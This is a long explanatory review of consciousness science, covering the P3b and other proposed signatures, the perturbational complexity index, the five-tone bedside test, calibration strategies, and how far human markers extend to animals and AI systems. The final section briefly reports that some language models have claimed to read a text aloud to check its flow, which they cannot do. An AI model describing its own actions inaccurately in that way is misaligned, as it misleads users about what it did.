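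The catalogue cannot settle the matter, because nobody has checked all the claims in it. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, compare the backlog of unchecked evidence for theories of consciousness to a replication crisis. They give an example from higher-order theories, involving people who have vivid visual hallucinations despite damage to the primary visual cortex. Hakwan Lau and David Rosenthal argued that these people have a higher-order thought about a visual state that does not exist, which would mean that the thought alone is enough for an experience. A later assessment found that one premise used a term in two senses, so the case, as it stands, does not support the theory.

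Mudrik's group has since improved its coding method. For *The UnconTrust Database for Studies of Unconscious Processing*, two people independently coded each study, and a steering committee that included Cleeremans, Lamme's critic Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Ned Block approved the rules for inclusion. The database also records whether researchers sorted trials or participants after collecting the data, so it could help show how many reports of unconscious processing depend on such sorting. For now, it covers mainly behavioural studies.

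### Goodale and Owen's case against grand theories

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, neuroscientists at Western University in Ontario, drew a harsher conclusion in *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026. Their answer is no, according to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* They argue that the theories are too vague and flexible to fail decisively, since supporters can explain away almost any result. Their main example is the Cogitate experiment, which contradicted predictions of both GNWT and IIT but left both theories largely intact.

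They point to Owen's own work with patients as an alternative. Twenty years ago his team asked a woman who was awake but showed no outward sign of awareness to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, which no grand theory had predicted. Some later patients used such tasks to answer yes-or-no questions.

The example shows that researchers can make important discoveries about consciousness without a grand theory. But the method works because the patient follows an instruction, which makes her brain response a kind of report, and most people would accept that someone who answers questions is conscious. The method avoids the dispute over what happens when a person sees something but gives no answer, which is where the signatures have failed.

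Supporters of the theories concede part of the criticism. At the 2022 debate Dehaene said that none of them, including his own, was yet precise enough to deserve the name "theory". When the speakers were asked what would change their minds, Dehaene said that GNWT would be in serious trouble if people could have two competing conscious experiences at once. Lamme said the decisive finding would be conscious experience without any recurrent processing. Boly said that IIT would face a serious challenge if estimates of φ, its measure of integrated information, were higher during a generalised seizure, when people lose consciousness. Fleming doubted that any single result could refute the higher-order theories. Researchers cannot yet run some of these tests. For example, nobody can calculate φ exactly for a whole brain.

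Goodale and Owen want researchers to collect solid data first and build new theories on them. The survey gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. In 41 per cent of the experiments, researchers had in effect collected data first and turned to a theory afterwards, and these experiments were among those that challenged theories less often. A flaw in an experiment's design affects the data just as much when they are collected without a theory.

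### Why many similar studies can count as one

The survey matters because people often judge a proposed signature by how many studies found it. That count is weak evidence if the studies share a design whose result has two explanations.

Take the P3b, and suppose that it either accompanies awareness or accompanies the use of a stimulus in a task. In an experiment where people report what they see, both hypotheses predict a P3b, say with a probability of 0.9. The strength of the evidence for one hypothesis over the other is the ratio of these probabilities:

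0.9 / 0.9 = 1

The likelihood ratios from a hundred such experiments still multiply to 1. Together, the experiments show beyond doubt that the wave is real, but they don't help decide what it means.

Suppose people see a stimulus they don't need for their task, and no P3b appears. The probability of this result is 0.1 if the wave accompanies awareness and 0.9 if it accompanies the task, so a single experiment favours the task explanation by 9 to 1. A second experiment with the same design adds less than another factor of nine, because any hidden flaw, such as people not having seen the stimulus after all, would probably affect both.

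The case against the P3b is strong because the evidence comes from several designs with different weaknesses, so no single flaw easily explains why the wave disappeared in all of them.

The same reasoning weakens the case for the VAN. Most of the recent studies that detected it required participants to give a report, so they add little evidence that it occurs without one.

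## Measures of the state of consciousness: the perturbational complexity index

The P3b and the VAN concern what an awake person notices. A doctor treating an unresponsive patient first needs to know whether the patient is conscious at all, and behaviour is often misleading. According to *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* (2021), about 40 per cent of first diagnoses prove wrong when a specialist examines the patient. About 15 per cent of the patients whom specialists judge to be unconscious show brain activity that suggests otherwise.

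The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Marcello Massimini, Giulio Tononi and their colleagues developed it from an idea that also underlies integrated information theory (IIT). They hold that consciousness requires brain areas to affect one another (integration) and to do different things (differentiation). PCI is at most a rough stand-in for φ, IIT's own measure.

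### From a magnetic pulse to a number

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the calculation, which has four steps.

1. A coil beside the head sends a magnetic pulse through the skull, which makes the neurons underneath fire. The researchers repeat this about 200 times while 60 electrodes record voltages on the scalp.
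2. They average the recordings and estimate where in the cortex the activity came from.
3. They turn the first 300 ms after the pulse into a grid, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse evoked statistically significant activity there at that moment, and 0 if it did not.
4. They compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the one behind zip files. It counts how many distinct pieces are needed to rebuild the grid. They then divide this count by the count expected for a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s.

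*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

PCI = *c* ÷ (*L* × *H* / log₂ *L*)

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the number of pieces, *L* the number of cells and *p* the share of cells that contain 1. A grid with few active cells is easy to compress whatever its pattern, and the entropy *H* corrects for this.

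Two small grids each show four places at four moments, and each has eight active cells. In the regular grid, the second and fourth places are active at every moment. The irregular grid has no such pattern. The algorithm goes through each grid moment by moment and starts a new piece whenever the next stretch no longer copies something earlier.

| Grid | Cells, moment by moment | Pieces | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
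| Regular | 0101 0101 0101 0101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| Irregular | 0110 0101 1100 0101 | 0, 1, 10, 010, 111, 000, 101 | 7 |

With *L* = 16 and *H* = 1, the expected count is 16 / 4 = 4, so the two grids score 0.75 and 1.75. The second score exceeds 1 because the formula for the expected count is accurate only for large grids. In a grid of a million cells, a tenth of them active, the expected count is about 23,500. A response that needed 12,900 pieces would have a PCI of 0.55, and one that needed 5,400 would have 0.23.

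A response can score low because it stays local or because it is widespread but repetitive, and Casali and colleagues found both in one volunteer. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses across the cortex, with a PCI of 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse evoked only a brief response near the coil (0.21). A stronger pulse activated much of the cortex, but many areas stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds, so the grid was repetitive (0.23). Measuring only how far the activity spread would have made this second sleeping response look like a conscious one.

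### Fixing the scale on people who can answer

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed.

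| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia (midazolam, xenon or propofol) | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

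Among healthy people, the waking and unconscious values did not overlap. Among patients, the highest value in a vegetative state was 0.31 and the lowest in a minimally conscious state was 0.32. Each group had only six patients, so one more could easily have closed this narrow gap, and the researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) provided a stricter test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first measured 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. The conditions included wakefulness, unconsciousness, and states in which people are conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. The cut-off that best separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions was 0.31, and it made no errors.

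That score is perfect partly because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit these 150 people. They then tested it unchanged on 81 patients who could not communicate. It classed 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 82 to 99 per cent). *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) applied the same cut-off to an independently collected sample, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, bringing the total to 47 of 50.

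Results from patients in a vegetative state are harder to interpret. In the first study 9 of 43 scored above the cut-off, and in the second 4 of 11. These patients might be conscious but unable to show it, or PCI might be wrong about them, and nobody can ask them to find out. Suppose that 15 per cent of the 43 patients were conscious, and that PCI flagged 95 per cent of conscious patients and 5 per cent of unconscious ones. It would then flag about eight patients, two of them wrongly. The observed nine is consistent with these assumptions, but also with others, and the 15 per cent itself comes from brain recordings.

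The most recent clinical papers add limited new evidence. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), a review by an international expert group, reports a sensitivity of 91.9 per cent for PCI-ST, a faster version of PCI that skips locating the activity in the cortex. In *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026), PCI perfectly separated responsive from unresponsive people in a sample of 17, but the PCI values came from earlier studies.

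*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial explanation for low scores in patients who are awake. It links the scores to moments when cortical neurons fall silent after being activated, as they do in deep sleep. The silence cuts off the chain of responses.

### Unresponsive but dreaming

People who are awake can respond and people in deep sleep can't, so PCI might measure responsiveness rather than consciousness. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, using three anaesthetics, each given to six healthy volunteers until they stopped responding altogether. People who wake from ketamine often describe dreams.

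| Drug | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI unresponsive | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | no experience |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | no experience |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | long, vivid dreams, from all six |

All three groups were equally unresponsive, so PCI was not tracking behaviour. It was also not simply tracking slow brain waves, a classic sign of deep sleep, because ketamine produced some of those too. Casali and colleagues had a similar result from one volunteer, who scored 0.46 during rapid eye movement sleep and reported a dream on waking.

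### Why this contrast has held up better

PCI avoids most of the problems that undermined the content signatures. People don't have to attend to a stimulus, decide about it or remember it, so the signal can't reflect a task. The P3b, however, depends largely on whether people use what they see. Researchers also ask people about a whole period of sleep or anaesthesia, rather than sorting near-identical trials by their answers. This leaves much less room for a shifting criterion or for glimpses that people fail to report.

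The differences are also large. In Casali and colleagues' healthy volunteers, the index averaged 0.55 awake and 0.23 unconscious, with standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.04. The averages are about seven standard deviations apart, so one measurement is enough to classify a person as awake or unconscious. By contrast, in the experiment that compared touches, sights and sounds, the best classifiers for noticed stimuli were right about 53 per cent of the time.

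Researchers fixed the index's cut-off on one group and applied it to another, so they could not adjust it to suit the patients' results. Dream reports also gave them a benchmark, since almost everyone accepts that a person who describes a dream was conscious while dreaming. The proposed signatures of conscious content had no such benchmark, because researchers disagree about which stimuli an inattentive person consciously sees.

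*Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 182 studies that used this or a related measure of complexity. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found more complexity when people were conscious. Sarasso and colleagues contrast this with simpler measures that fail in particular cases. For example, the brain's energy use falls in deep sleep but rises during a generalised seizure, although people lose consciousness in both.

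This unanimity is impressive, but it should not be counted as 182 separate confirmations, because several of the reviewers developed PCI, journals tend to publish positive results, and most of the studies made the same kinds of comparison, such as between waking and sleep or anaesthesia.

### What the comparison leaves open

Waking and deep sleep differ in more than consciousness. In deep sleep, brain chemistry changes, muscles relax, and people stop forming memories and responding to sounds. Results with ketamine rule out responsiveness as the explanation for PCI, but they don't rule out chemistry. Sarasso and colleagues note that ketamine raises acetylcholine levels in the cortex, as dreaming sleep does, while propofol and xenon silence neurons by other mechanisms. PCI might therefore measure a prerequisite for experience, a cortical state that usually allows it, rather than experience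 itself.

The direct way to find out is to compare people in the same state, some of whom are having an experience and some of whom are not. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) tried this with 20 volunteers under propofol in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*. The dose was high enough that only a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle and a loud call would rouse them. The researchers woke each volunteer up to three times and immediately asked what they had experienced.

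Volunteers reported an experience after 24 of the 52 awakenings, reported no experience after 5, and gave no usable answer after 23. PCI-ST, which uses a different scale from PCI, fell from an average of 53.6 in wakefulness to 22.1 under sedation. But it averaged 21.7 before reports of an experience and 27.3 before reports of no experience. This small difference was the opposite of what would be expected if PCI-ST tracked experience, and it was not statistically reliable.

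With only five reports of no experience, the study could have missed a real difference. The PCI-ST recordings also covered several minutes and ended a minute before the awakening, so they may have missed the dream. The researchers cite an earlier sleep study by Nieminen and colleagues, in which the brain's response to the pulse did differ with reported experience, but only just before people woke. PCI may be too slow to detect brief experiences.

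More seriously, people reported experiences in 24 of the 29 awakenings with a usable answer, although their scores were as low as those usually found in "unconscious" people. People in other anaesthesia studies also reported experiences, at rates that varied with the drug. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* (2023), 4 of 11 people interviewed after unresponsiveness under propofol reported experiences, as did 15 of 18 under dexmedetomidine. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), which woke people from both sedation and sleep, found that most unresponsive people had been having internally generated experiences.

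None of Sarasso and colleagues' propofol volunteers reported anything. This may be because their sedation was deeper, or because they answered only after the drug had worn off and had forgotten by then. Sarasso and colleagues thought it unlikely that everyone had forgotten. But propofol impairs memory, and a benchmark built on later reports can't distinguish people who didn't dream from people who forgot their dreams. If some of the "unconscious" people in the benchmark had been dreaming, the cut-off would still have separated the two groups perfectly, because the dreamers would have had low scores and no reports.

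PCI mainly errs by being low in people who are conscious, so a low value does not show that a person is unconscious. A high value remains good evidence that a person is, or could be, conscious. Bajwa and colleagues go further and advise against calling low-complexity states unconscious. Alternatively, dreams under propofol may be fainter than waking experience, and PCI may be low for that reason, but this explanation is not obvious given that volunteers' dream reports included stories about wolves.

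PCI also doesn't measure what a person experiences. In healthy, awake people, Casali and colleagues found no reliable effect of stimulation site or of whether the eyes were open. A volunteer who sees a faint face and one who misses it should both score around 0.55, so PCI can't be used to determine whether the P3b, the VAN or activity in prefrontal cortex accompanies the experience of the face. It doesn't favour workspace theory or IIT either, since supporters of both expect a conscious brain to be complex.

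PCI also requires the pulse to reach working cortex, because a pulse to damaged tissue can give a falsely low score. Clinicians therefore stimulate several places and keep the highest value, though each extra place raises the chance that an unconscious patient crosses the cut-off by accident. The method needs at least 60 electrodes and does not suit everyone. In Bajwa and colleagues' study, 3 of the 20 volunteers had no usable recordings with pulses. Researchers have adapted PCI to electrodes inside animals' brains and to AI models, but the cut-off of 0.31 comes from human scalp recordings and does not apply to either.

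### Five tones at the bedside

The local-global test is the five-tone test that Bekinschtein and colleagues published in 2009. Unlike PCI, it tests for a response to something the patient hears. The tones come in groups of five, and the last tone is either the same as the first four (AAAAA) or different (AAAAB). In some blocks, about 80 per cent of the groups are AAAAB. Someone who has noticed this pattern will be surprised by AAAAA, even though all five of its tones are identical.

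The auditory cortex responds to an odd final tone even without attention, but only someone who has followed the tones over many seconds can be surprised when all five tones in a group are the same (AAAAA). To measure this "global effect", researchers subtract the response to frequent groups from the response to rare ones and look for a late, widespread wave that includes the P3b.

To pass the test, a patient must not only be conscious but also hear the tones, stay alert, hold each group in memory and discover the rule. If 90 per cent of conscious patients could hear well enough, 70 per cent of those stayed alert and 60 per cent of those worked out the rule, only 38 per cent would pass. Even healthy people can fail. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (2023) describes a version that measures the pupils instead of brain waves. When volunteers listened without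 being told to count the rare groups, only those who had discovered the rule for themselves showed the pupil response.

Sarasso and colleagues conclude that the P3b has low sensitivity for consciousness in patients. Dehaene nevertheless points out that doctors routinely use the P3b test to look for residual consciousness, and that a positive result can be valuable. The 2021 study of the global effect found that patients who show the effect are also more likely to recover, though it could predict recovery without showing that the patient is already conscious.

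Positive results aren't conclusive either. In 2015 Athina Tzovara, Marzia De Lucia and colleagues reported that some comatose patients responded to violations of the global pattern. Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the test, and his colleagues replied that these patients' brains might have been tracking simpler statistical regularities. If the finding holds, it would be a serious problem for the test. *Complex auditory regularity processing across levels of consciousness in coma*, a registered report, sets out in advance how researchers will look for such responses at different depths of coma.

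### Using both on the same patient

PCI and the local-global test fail for largely different reasons. A deaf or inattentive patient can score high on PCI, and a patient with damaged cortex under the coil might still follow the tones. Together, the two tests can give four combinations of results.

| PCI | Global effect | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | Present | The patient is very probably conscious and is following sounds |
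| High | Absent | The patient may well be conscious but not hear, attend to or remember the tones |
| Low | Present | One test is wrong, so doctors should repeat both and try other places for the pulse |
| Low | Absent | There is no sign of consciousness, which is not proof that it is absent |

The second row will be common, because a test with many false negatives often disagrees with one that has few, so it doesn't count against PCI. For the same reason, adding the tones finds few extra conscious patients. If PCI misses 5 in every 100 conscious patients and the tone test detects 38 per cent of those, the combination finds about two more, but it also adds any false alarms from the tone test. The main benefit of adding the tones is that families and carers can learn from a global effect that the patient can follow what happens around them, which PCI can't show.

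PCI can also help researchers check the P3b as a signature of conscious content. Unresponsive patients can't report whether they noticed the rare groups, but researchers can look at how often the global effect is missing in patients who have a high PCI and whose auditory cortex still responds to an odd tone. If it is often missing, that would be further evidence that the P3b is a poor test for consciousness, although it would not show whether those patients had consciously heard the tones.

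The reverse case, a P3b in someone with a low PCI, is harder to interpret. It might mean that PCI has missed a conscious person, but only if the P3b is a reliable sign of consciousness, which is in dispute. Both measures also ultimately depend on what people could report, PCI through the benchmark group and the tone test through volunteers who noticed the rule. Their agreement therefore can't show whether someone had an experience that left no trace in memory or behaviour.

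## Criteria a marker should meet before it is extended

Every proposed signature, including PCI and the tone test, depends on what people can report. This causes little trouble when a patient resembles the volunteers, but an octopus can't report anything. Makers of thermometers can check a new one against an old one in the same water, but no instrument measures consciousness directly. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast *Can we measure consciousness with Dr. Tim Bayne*, the philosopher Tim Bayne describes something like a thermometer that you could point at anything as the "holy grail" of research on tests for consciousness.

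### Calibration without a standard

The first thermometers could not be checked against older ones. *Calibration in Consciousness Science* (Matthias Michel, 2023) describes how people instead compared early thermoscopes, which showed changes in heat, with their own sense of touch. They knew that touch could mislead them, but the two agreed in ordinary cases, which gave people some reason to trust the thermoscope.

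They then needed a case where touch went wrong. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The water can't be both, so touch must be wrong. The thermoscope gave no such contradiction. It was as accurate as touch where people had reason to trust touch, and more accurate where they did not.

Michel thinks researchers can do the same with two imperfect ways of finding out whether someone saw a stimulus. One is performance, or how well the person can tell stimuli apart, which deserves some trust because people who see something better are more likely to be conscious of it. The other is the person's own report, which deserves some trust because people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The two agree for large, clear pictures but disagree in blindsight, where people with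 damage to the primary visual cortex can identify things they deny seeing. Michel trusts the report in this case, because such patients could probably tell if they were seeing.

His second method needs only one procedure and a model of its errors. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and Ray Dolan had people decide whether masked letters formed a word and then bet either 50 pence or £5 on their answer. High bets should show that people knew what they had seen, but people who hate losing money might bet low even when they knew. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an unbiased person and a loss-averse person would bet at each level of performance. The volunteers bet like the loss-averse person. Other researchers later designed bets without losses.

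In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, Andy McKilliam objects that the thermometer story leaves out the hard part. In the water, one sensation contradicts another, which shows that touch is unreliable. But blindsight patients consistently say they see nothing, and their answers don't show whether they are right or have faint experiences they fail to acknowledge. People may also trust performance as a sign of consciousness only because the two go together in their own experience, in which case performance is a weak check on reports. McKilliam proposes looking for an underlying regularity that explains most cases and using it to judge the disputed ones.

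### Working outwards from adults who can report

Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, turn this idea into a procedure, the iterative natural-kind strategy. A natural kind is a category, such as heat, that reflects how nature is organised rather than what people find convenient to group together. If consciousness is one, conscious beings share an underlying nature, and good tests for it should agree with each other. The strategy has four steps:

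1. Try many plausible tests on adults who can report, and trust the tests that agree.
2. Apply those tests, and any new ones that suit, to a neighbouring population, such as sedated adults, unresponsive patients, infants or animals closely related to humans.
3. See which tests still agree there, and revise how far to trust each one, including for the adults in the first step.
4. Take the revised judgments to a more distant population.

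The third step lets later findings correct the starting point, just as people now trust a thermometer over how hot something feels. Bayne and colleagues leave open how to measure distance. A newborn baby may be closer to an adult human than an octopus is in brain anatomy, while the octopus may be closer in some mental abilities.

When tests disagree, the answer depends on how often each one errs. Suppose a patient imagines playing tennis when asked, but shows no sign of following the plot of a film. Say the first test detects 40 per cent of conscious patients and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unconscious ones, and the second detects 50 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent. The evidence for consciousness is then

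(0.40 / 0.02) × (0.50 / 0.90) ≈ 11

so the odds that the patient is conscious rise elevenfold. If 15 per cent of such patients are conscious, the probability for this one is about 66 per cent. The multiplication is valid only if the tests err independently. Two tests that both require hearing will both miss a deaf patient.

### The starting cases are all human

Every test in the first step comes from adults who can report. If consciousness in an octopus has a different physical basis, tests refined on people could miss it, and researchers would mistake their failure for a lack of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues consider this the most pressing objection and offer three replies:

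- Any conclusion about who is conscious has to start from cases people agree on.
- There is no evidence so far that consciousness has more than one underlying nature.
- Measures of complexity agree across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, which suggests the strategy already works.

The first reply is strong. The second is weaker because a search that starts from human tests is poorly suited to finding another kind of consciousness. The third concerns only humans.

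*To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (Brown, Paul and Birch, 2024) proposes including many animal species from the beginning. Researchers can already test animals for advanced forms of learning, for signs that they monitor their own knowledge, and for dream-like sleep, during which an octopus's skin changes colour. Comparing many species and life stages would show more clearly which tests give matching results. Brown, Paul and Birch also ask whether PCI tracks experience or only states such as coma and sleep.

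In a reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), Bayne and colleagues agree that animals should not come last. But they point out that researchers associate dream-like sleep with experience only because people describe their dreams. This seems right, because results that match across many species could show that the tests measure the same thing, but only the human cases give a reason to think that it is consciousness rather than, say, general learning ability.

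### Seven criteria and six candidates

The strategy does not specify how good a test must be before researchers take it to another population. The failures of the human signatures suggest seven requirements:

1. The marker persists when people see a stimulus but have no use for it. The P3b showed why this matters.
2. It differs between seen and missed stimuli wherever people are attending.
3. It appears whichever technique hides the stimulus, since masking and the attentional blink leave different activity on "unseen" trials.
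4. It appears in comparisons that do not sort trials or people by their answers.
5. It is absent when experience is absent.
6. Researchers with no stake in the result find it in preregistered experiments.
7. Its definition applies outside the human cortex. An octopus has no parietal scalp on which to look for a wave.

In the table, "partly" means the evidence is mixed or incomplete, and "untested" means no suitable experiment seems to exist. "With reports" means the signal meets the criterion only in experiments where people report.

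| Criterion | P3b | Ignition | Frontal activation | Gamma synchrony | VAN | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Persists without report | No | Partly | Partly | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Separates from attention | No | Untested | Partly | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| 3. Several hiding techniques | With reports | Partly | With reports | Partly | Partly | Does not apply |
| 4. Not produced by sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
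| 5. Absent without experience | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 6. Neutral, preregistered replication | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Definition beyond human cortex | No | Partly | Mammals only | Yes | No | Partly |

The gamma column covers synchrony between areas, as originally proposed, rather than the strength of gamma rhythms. The VAN persists without a report, but it scores lower on the fifth criterion because it also grew when people missed nearly every face. The sixth row may soon change for the VAN and the P3b, because Pitts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a registered meta-analysis of both as in press.

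PCI does best, but it measures the state of consciousness, so it cannot replace the others as a marker of content. The third criterion does not apply to it because measuring PCI does not involve hiding a stimulus. The nearest equivalent is that PCI falls whether people lose consciousness through sleep, anaesthesia or brain injury. The fifth criterion covers only false alarms, while PCI's main known error is a low score in people who later describe dreams. Using a marker to show that an animal is *not* conscious would require an eighth criterion, that the marker is present whenever experience is.

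Adding up the columns would be misleading because some failures matter more than others. The P3b's failure on the first criterion removes most of the reason to link it with consciousness, while a failure on the seventh only limits where researchers can use a marker.

A marker could meet all seven criteria and still be only a prerequisite or a consequence of experience. Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, notes that this is often unclear even in humans. The distinction matters little when assessing patients, because a reliable prerequisite or consequence is still useful evidence. It matters more in other species, which might meet the same need in another way, and still more in machines.

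### The Cogitate design in monkeys and mice

Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to run the Cogitate experiment in two other species. They will use fine probes to record single neurons in prefrontal, parietal and sensory areas at once, which is rarely possible in people. The animals respond only to targets, so the researchers can analyse how the brain responds to stimuli that require no action.

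| | Macaques | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | Faces and objects | Striped patterns and tones |
| Usual duration | 0.5 or 1.5 s | 0.5 or 1.5 s |
| Response to a target | Look towards a green circle | Lick a water spout |
| Areas treated as prefrontal | Areas 45 and 46 | Anterior cingulate and orbital frontal areas |
| Interference with those areas | Electrical stimulation | Silencing with light |
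| Masked trials | Some | None |

The test in the second-last row is the main advance, because the human experiment could only record brain activity. GNWT passes if disturbing prefrontal cortex changes how accurately a classifier can identify the stimulus from parietal activity. In mice, accuracy must fall. IIT passes if a classifier can still identify the stimulus from parietal or sensory activity. Both theories could pass, for example if accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent. IIT's test is also easy to pass, because sensory neurons respond selectively to stimuli even under general anaesthesia.

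Other parts of the plan respond to problems in the human study. Gibbons and colleagues will treat a Bayes factor as strong evidence only if it is above 10 or below 1/10, a standard that the human data on missing gamma synchrony did not meet. They also say that GNWT has only a "weak theoretical commitment" to a second ignition when a stimulus disappears, so failing to find one again would count little against the theory.

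The seventh criterion is hard to apply even among mammals. The researchers had to choose which mouse areas correspond to human prefrontal cortex, so if a signal is missing, they may have looked in the wrong place. They also expect responses to come earlier in mice, partly because mouse brains are smaller, so a marker defined by a fixed 300 ms delay would fail in mice for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

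The plan can show whether signals that accompany clear perception in people also accompany clear stimuli in related brains. It cannot show that monkeys or mice are conscious, because the researchers assume that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli. They assume this because the stimuli are strong, long and free of competition, and they cite earlier evidence for consciousness in both species.

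The masked trials come closest to testing the fifth criterion. Brief trials will show the monkeys a 20 ms picture followed by a mask, the picture alone, or the mask alone, each a third of the time. But the monkeys' eye movements show whether they identified a target, not whether they experienced it. Letting animals bet on their answers might help. Michel cites an experiment in which rats judged the tilt of a pattern, then either waited for a possible sugar pellet or started a new trial at once. An unsure rat has little reason to wait, so waiting can serve as a rough substitute for a report. However, it measures confidence, which can differ from experience.

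### If no marker passes

No candidate in the table meets all seven criteria, so requiring all of them would leave no marker to use. Doctors would have to give up PCI, which detected 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients in its main validation study.

Michel offers a more workable standard, by which a procedure is accurate enough for a purpose if a more accurate one would have led to the same conclusion. A doctor who finds a high PCI in a patient needs to know that unconscious people rarely score high, but doesn't need to know whether the index applies to fish, which would be decisive for someone testing fish. By this standard, a known error is less serious than an unknown one. If 95 per cent of conscious beings pass a test, and 5 per cent of unconscious ones also do, a pass multiplies the odds of consciousness by 19. If 20 per cent of the unconscious ones pass, it still multiplies them by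 nearly 5. If nobody knows what share of unconscious ones pass, as with octopuses, nobody can say how much a pass should change the odds.

Some of these criteria may be wrong. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* argues that even in vision, the place, timing and flow of the activity linked to awareness change with circumstances, so the search for one generic correlate may fail. If so, the third criterion would reject genuine correlates because they appear with only some techniques. But having many human correlates would also make extension harder, because researchers would not know which one to look for in another species.

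In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (*The Transmitter*, September 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, whose experiments did much to discredit the P3b, question a more basic assumption. They blame the field's impasse on the belief that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations, and suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

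Experimenters usually assume that a person who sees a picture experiences it after about the same delay on every trial, and often for as long as it stays on the screen. The prediction that posterior activity should last as long as the picture depends on this, as does the assumption that a monkey consciously sees a face for a full 1.5 s. If experience is uneven, some of the moments that researchers average together would contain no experience of the picture, so a missing signal would be harder to interpret.

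Gaps in experience would not easily explain why the P3b nearly disappeared in Pitts's experiment with hidden squares. On their own, they would do so only if people had experienced about one square in thirteen. Supporters could also use the idea to excuse any failed prediction unless they can say in advance when the gaps should occur. Researchers could check for gaps by asking people at unpredictable moments what they are experiencing, much as the Cogitate video game does.

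## Using human signatures to judge artificial systems

Nobody can record a P3b from an AI system, because the P3b is a voltage measured at the scalp. But the wave mattered only because of what researchers inferred from it. Workspace theorists inferred from a positive voltage at about 400 ms that the brain was broadcasting a stimulus across a wide network, and inferred from the broadcast that the person was conscious of the stimulus. Broadcasting is a function, something the brain does with the stimulus, so a machine might perform it without producing the voltage.

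The VAN and frontal activation are also measurements of brain activity. Gamma synchrony could in principle occur in a machine, but most AI systems compute in discrete steps and have no rhythms to align. Ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining jump in activity, is harder to classify because it can also occur in an artificial network. Finding it there would not establish a broadcast, since a light switch also flips abruptly and stays flipped without broadcasting anything.

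When people are aware of a stimulus but show no P3b, either broadcast can occur without a P3b, or people can be conscious of something their brains do not broadcast. Pitts's experiment with hidden squares points to the first explanation, because people could have reported squares that evoked no P3b. The wave therefore seems a poor sign of broadcast, at least if "broadcast" means that information is available for use, whether or not anything uses it.

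### What the indicator lists take from human experiments

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most influential way to look for such functions in machines. Butlin, Long and colleagues take neuroscientific theories of consciousness, work out which properties a conscious AI system would have if each theory were right, and check the system for those indicators. Each indicator raises or lowers the probability that the system is conscious, but none is conclusive.

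Researchers examine how an artificial system works because its own statements are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that language models learn to imitate human descriptions of experience, and that developers then train them in how to answer questions about consciousness. Some models have claimed to read a text aloud to check its flow, which they cannot do.

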